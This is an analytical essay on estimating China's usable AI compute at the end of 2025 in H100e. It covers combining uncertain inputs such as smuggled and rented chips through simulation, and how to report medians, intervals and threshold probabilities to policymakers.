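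Professionals also set their intervals too narrow when forecasting in their own field, so the problem isn't limited to trivia questions on unfamiliar subjects. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from financial executives over ten years. The actual return fell inside the executives' 80% intervals only 36% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, those intervals were about 37% as wide as they needed to be, close to the worst cases that Soll and Klayman found.

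Regular feedback doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore (2024) examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants soon learn how their quarterly predictions turned out. On average, the forecasters were 53% confident in their forecasts but right only 23% of the time. Analysts of Chinese compute get far less feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

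A simulation doesn't prevent this kind of overconfidence, because people choose its input ranges. If an analyst multiplies several independent lognormal quantities and gives each a range only 40% as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale, the product's range will be too narrow by the same factor.

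## How wide the combined range should be and how to report it

The complete total below estimates how much AI compute, in H100e, companies based in mainland China could use on December 31, 2025. Like most published figures, it counts chips from delivery, even if they were not running yet, and does not subtract retired chips.

Chips in mainland China are counted by location, even if one Chinese company rents them from another. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Any such servers there at the end of 2025 count as smuggled chips, not rented compute.

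### Inputs for the worked total

| Category | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 470,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk's range |
| Domestic production | 785,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk's range |
| Smuggled chips | 640,000 | 240,000 to 1.7 million | Epoch AI's two estimates; their correlation of 0.5 is a judgment |
| Rented compute | 1.2 million | 500,000 to 3 million | Judgment |

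Making all four distributions lognormal is also a judgment. That choice puts the median for domestic production at 785,000, between the 904,000 implied by SemiAnalysis's count of Huawei chips and the 760,000 implied by Bernstein's.

The range for rented compute matters most and has the weakest support. It starts below King's lower bound of 670,000, in case some of the reported clusters were not yet running, and ends at a third of King's upper bound of 9 million.

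The simulation needs three more inputs, and all of them are judgments:

- There is a 50% chance that smuggled and rented compute don't overlap. Otherwise, the overlap is anywhere from zero to 20% of the smuggled compute. At the median for smuggling, the maximum is about 128,000 H100e, slightly more than Megaspeed's missing chips.
- The errors for smuggled and rented compute have a correlation of 0.5, because both estimates depend on what reporters missed. The other errors are independent.
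- The total could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 in either direction (as a 90% range) for reasons that the four categories leave out.

One run might draw 480,000 H100e of legal imports, 750,000 of domestic chips, 900,000 of smuggled chips and 1.4 million of rented compute. If the overlap is 10% of the smuggled compute, subtracting that 90,000 leaves 3.44 million. If the last factor is 0.9, multiplying by it gives a total of about 3.1 million.

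| Version of the total | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3.2 million | 2.2 to 5.3 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 between smuggled and rented | 3.2 million | 2.1 to 5.6 million |
| Perfect links between all four categories | 3.1 million | 1.7 to 6.3 million |
| Correlation of 0.5, widened for omitted errors | 3.2 million | 1.9 to 5.9 million |

The last row gives the combined range. It is wider than ChinaTalk's 1.8 to 4.8 million, mainly because the upper ends for smuggled and rented compute are higher. Subtracting the overlap lowers the average by only about 1%.

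### Widening for errors outside the model

A simulation covers only the errors its builder included. It can't allow for a mistake in the spreadsheet, such as the failure to subtract Oracle's chips, which inflated Epoch AI's world total by 5%. It also leaves out the small chip designers whose sales nobody could find, and any error in the ratings used to convert every chip to H100e.

The factor of 1.3 is based on how far off similar figures turned out to be. Epoch AI's model estimated 7% less computing power than Nvidia's own figures. China's official total differs from ChinaTalk's count of chips in China by 12% to 18%, depending on whether the count includes smuggled chips. The largest correction, to the computing power of Google's chips, was 36%. A factor of 1.3 covers all of these except the 36% correction, though 1.2 or 1.5 would also be reasonable.

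This allowance widens the interval less than one might expect because the errors are independent. Each end moves away from the median according to this formula:

new distance = √(old distance² + (ln 1.3)²)

On a logarithmic scale, the original upper end was ln(5.6 ÷ 3.2) = 0.56 above the median. The allowance raises that distance to 0.62, which puts the new upper end at 5.9 million. Multiplying the original upper end by 1.3, which gives 7.3 million, would assume that the worst omitted errors always accompany the highest counts.

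Another approach is to stretch the published ranges to correct for overconfidence. If the errors are independent, ChinaTalk's four ranges give a total of 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e. If those ranges were only 40% as wide as they should be, as in the worst cases that Soll and Klayman found, the corrected interval would be about 1.4 to 6.5 million. The upper end is plausible, but the lower end is hard to believe because the Chinese government reports capacity equivalent to 1.6 million H100s inside the country alone. Stretching is a reasonable fallback when there is no other evidence about the size of the errors, but the inputs used here have already been widened, so stretching them too would correct for the same problem twice.

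### Owned compute and usable compute

The first three categories give the compute in mainland China, which is nearly the same as the compute Chinese companies own. With the same allowance for omitted errors, the mainland total has a median of 1.9 million H100e and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.3 million. The official Chinese total is inside that interval, somewhat below the median.

An analyst should publish this as a separate result next to the 3.2 million for usable compute. Averaging the two would make no sense because they measure different things. Readers can't recover the range for rented compute by subtracting the two intervals. The lower ends differ by 0.6 million and the upper ends by 2.6 million, but the actual input range is 0.5 to 3 million.

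The owned total doesn't depend on the cloud estimate, while the usable total changes a great deal with it.

| Range for rented compute (H100e) | Median, usable total | 90% interval, usable total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's, 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3.0 million | 2.0 to 4.9 million |
| The judgment above, 500,000 to 3 million | 3.2 million | 1.9 to 5.9 million |
| Chinese share of 3% to 50%, or 730,000 to 5.1 million | 3.5 million | 2.1 to 7.9 million |
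| Every value from 670,000 to 9 million equally likely | 6.8 million | 2.7 to 12 million |

The last row shows how much the total depends on the shape of the distribution assumed between King's bounds. The median more than doubles, and the upper end is over half of the world's AI compute. This row is not a serious estimate, because it treats 8 million H100e of Chinese rentals as no less likely than 1 million.

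The lower end of the range barely changes across the first three rows. The evidence that China could use at least about 2 million H100e is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could use no more than 6 million.

### Which inputs drive the width

The emissions guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) treat uncertainty analysis mainly as a way to decide which part of an inventory to improve first. For independent errors, their simpler method calculates how much each category contributes to the variance of the total:

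share of category i = σᵢ² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄²)

With ChinaTalk's ranges, smuggled chips and rented compute together account for about 90% of the variance, split almost evenly. With the wider inputs used here, rented compute accounts for 73%, smuggled chips for 24%, domestic production for 3% and legal imports for less than 1%.

If errors are linked, these shares are not well defined, because part of the variance comes from two categories jointly. Fixing one input at its median and rerunning the simulation avoids this problem.

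| Input known exactly | 90% interval for the usable total (H100e) | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | almost unchanged | less than 1% |
| Domestic production | almost unchanged | about 1% |
| Smuggled chips | 2.2 to 5.0 million | 29% |
| Rented compute | 2.3 to 4.5 million | 45% |

The simulation links the two uncertain inputs, so learning one also gives some information about the other. Knowing both would leave an interval of about 2.3 to 4.1 million, and nearly all of that width comes from the allowance for omitted errors.

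A perfect record of Nvidia's legal sales to China would therefore do little to narrow the range for this total, although those sales are the easiest part to study. Settling the argument over Huawei's output would also do little, at least for usable compute. Huawei's output matters more for a total of owned compute, and it will matter more in later years as its production grows.

### Data that would narrow the range

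Customer records from cloud companies would help most. The US review of rentals that Stanciuc describes began after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Even a partial result could be valuable, because with reliable totals for Oracle and the largest providers in Malaysia, the analyst would have to guess only about the smaller providers.

A survey of data centers can narrow the range for AI chips only if it separates AI halls from the rest. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, in a field where published estimates differ by a factor of 15. At 945 H100e per megawatt, 24 gigawatts would be 23 million H100e, more than Epoch AI counts in the world. Most of that capacity must therefore serve ordinary computing, use less efficient chips or stand empty.

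Customs records with prices look the most promising for smuggled chips. The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Malaysian and Chinese records could include many ordinary servers. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found that China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. Ordinary servers cost far less, so a large share of the imported servers must have contained AI chips.

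Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in the 2026 trade statistics. Some of these could have been licensed H200s, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licenses by November 2026. At eight chips per server and $400,000 per server, those chips would be worth about $2 billion.

This is good evidence of smuggling in 2026 but weaker evidence for the end of 2025, because the average price rose sharply only in 2026. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues find in China is also for late 2026. Monthly prices for 2024 and 2025 would show how many of the servers in the Malaysian gap were expensive enough to hold banned chips.

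### False precision

ChinaTalk writes that China bought 197,789 A100s before the October 2022 controls. That figure is too precise, because analysts had to guess China's share of the sales. "About 200,000" would better reflect the uncertainty, and the conversion to 62,363 H100e should be "about 60,000".

The endpoints of a range can also be falsely precise. ChinaTalk's interval for smuggled chips starts at 193,500 H100e, but this 5th percentile depends on guesses that could easily move it by 50,000.

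A digit may be too precise to report if a reasonable change in the assumptions alters it. In the worked total, assuming correlated rather than independent errors raises the upper end from 5.3 to 5.6 million, and the allowance for omitted errors raises it to 5.9 million. The tenths therefore depend mostly on judgment, so the headline should be "about 3 million, probably between 2 and 6 million". A table can keep the tenths so that readers can compare versions.

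Estimates should be rounded only after all calculations are done. The median is 1.9 million for compute in China and 1.2 million for rented compute, a ratio of about 1.6. Rounding these to 2 million and 1 million first would make it look as if China owns twice as much compute as it rents.

The economist Charles Manski makes a broader criticism in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), where he objects to exact predictions that rest on weak evidence. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast, given without a range, that health care reform would reduce US deficits by $138 billion over ten years. He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which analysts publish exact but contradictory numbers. The counts of 200,000 and 805,000 Huawei chips for 2025 are an example.

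Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. This suggests publishing results in layers. For rented compute, the first layer is King's interval of 670,000 to 9 million, which requires only that the press reports and the subtraction are right. The second adds the assumption that Chinese customers use 3% to 50% of the available chips, and the third narrows that share to 5% to 25%. A reader who rejects the third assumption can still use the second result.

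### What to publish with the total

A reader needs a few things to judge or reuse the number:

1. The date, the unit, and whether the total includes rented chips.
2. The median and the 90% interval, not a range without a stated probability.
3. The assumed links between errors, in words, with the result under at least one other assumption.
4. The inputs that are judgments rather than published evidence.
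5. An explanation for any missing range. Epoch AI tells its readers that a figure without an interval has no probabilistic model behind it, not that the researchers are certain of it.

The worked total could be reported like this: "At the end of 2025, companies based in mainland China could use about 3 million H100e of AI chips (90% interval: 2 to 6 million). About 1.9 million of this was in China (1.3 to 3.3 million). The 3 million total assumes that errors in the estimates of smuggled and rented chips have a correlation of 0.5. If all the errors moved together, the interval for that total would be 1.7 to 6.3 million before any allowance for omitted errors. The range for rented chips is based mainly on judgment."

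A single distribution can mislead when the total depends on one decision. According to ServerNews, the think tank IFP forecast in October 2026 that China's total would rise from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million of rented compute. A month later, the United States restricted large leases. If all the rented compute disappeared and nothing replaced it, the total would be 6.0 million. An analyst who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely should publish both, with their probabilities, instead of the average of 7.4 million.

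IFP's figure of 4.6 million for October 2026 is also well inside the interval for the end of 2025. This does not confirm the worked total, because an interval this wide can easily contain the right answer for a different date.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for writing intelligence analysis, separates likelihood from confidence. It assigns probability ranges to fixed terms for likelihood. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence describes how good the evidence is. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

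Separating how likely a statement is from how good the basis for that likelihood is helps with compute estimates. Heads on a coin toss has a 50% likelihood, and the basis for that figure is excellent. A simulation might give a statement about rented chips a 90% likelihood on a poor basis, because one analyst's judgment supplied the main input. New evidence could then change the 90% a lot.

ChinaTalk concludes that China probably smuggled as much compute as it bought legally, because its median estimates are 452,000 and 460,000 H100e. If the errors are independent, ChinaTalk's ranges imply about a 55% chance that China smuggled more than it bought legally. The higher smuggling estimate used here raises that to about 70%. An analyst could write: "China likely smuggled more compute than it imported legally. We have low confidence in this judgment because most of the smuggling estimate depends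 on a guessed detection rate and a few dealers' reported sales."

### The probability of exceeding a threshold

Policymakers often need to know whether the total is above some limit. A simulation answers this directly:

probability = runs above the threshold ÷ all runs

Moolenaar has proposed capping China's compute at 10% of America's. If the world has 20 million H100e and the United States can use all of it that China can't, the cap is one-eleventh of that total, or about 1.8 million H100e.

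The probability that usable compute was above that threshold at the end of 2025 is about 97%. This figure doesn't depend much on the disputed assumptions. It falls to about 90% if the errors in all four categories are perfectly correlated, and to 93% if the world total is 22 million. It rises to about 99% with the wider estimate of rented compute, which is based on a Chinese share of 3% to 50%.

For compute in mainland China alone, the probability is only about 60%. Legislators have to decide whether the cap should include rented chips, and research on smuggling cannot settle that question.

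### Are such wide ranges useless?

Manski retells a story, possibly apocryphal, about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number. His complaint is fair in one respect, since an official has to choose one policy.

But the official may not need a narrow range to choose a policy. At any total between 1.9 and 5.9 million H100e, the United States could have at least twice as much compute as China, on the generous assumption above. A policy that depends only on an American lead at the end of 2025 would therefore be the same at both ends of the range. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would also be the same, if its purpose is to find out how much compute China rents.

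When the choice does change within the range, the probability can be combined with the costs. Suppose a measure is worthwhile only if China's compute exceeds a threshold. Taking it needlessly costs C, and failing to take it when it was needed costs L. If p is the probability that the total is above the threshold, acting has the lower expected cost when:

L ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

At a probability of 97%, the measure is worthwhile even if failing to act does only about 3% as much harm as acting needlessly. At 60%, failing to act has to do at least two-thirds as much harm. Officials may disagree about how large those harms are, but they can see what they disagree about. A single estimate of 1.8 million, equal to the cap, would not help them decide.

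Describing what each end of the range would mean also helps. Epoch AI explains that at the low end of its smuggling estimate (290,000), smuggling is a secondary source of compute, and most of it has already led to an indictment or an investigation. At the high end (1.6 million), smuggling exceeds legal channels. These are different situations for an enforcement agency, and the numbers alone don't make that obvious.

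The range is too wide for some decisions. An agency couldn't license just enough chips to bring China to a fixed total with an uncertainty of 4 million H100e. Publishing a narrower interval would only hide that problem until the agency had approved the wrong amount.

### How readers respond to ranges

Analysts sometimes leave out ranges because they fear losing readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read figures on topics such as unemployment and migration, with or without the uncertainty stated. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it only slightly. A verbal statement that the number was uncertain reduced trust more.

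Words for probabilities have a similar weakness. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues (2009), people who read sentences from IPCC reports took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the 90% or more that the panel intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning. The terms in Directive 203 probably need numbers next to them too.

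Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found in *At Home on the Range?* (2015) that readers also vary widely in how they imagine the distribution of values within a range. Adding a best estimate made readers more likely to see the middle values as more probable than the ends, and a simple graph reduced the differences between readers. Someone who sees only "2 to 6 million" might reasonably think 6 million is as likely as 3 million, so the median should always accompany the interval.

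Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) ran the experiment closest to reporting a threshold probability. They asked participants to decide whether to pay for salting roads, based on a forecast of the overnight low. Those who also received the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who got only a temperature. However, participants knew exactly what the salt cost and how much they would lose if the roads froze, and nobody can give officials equivalent figures for export controls.
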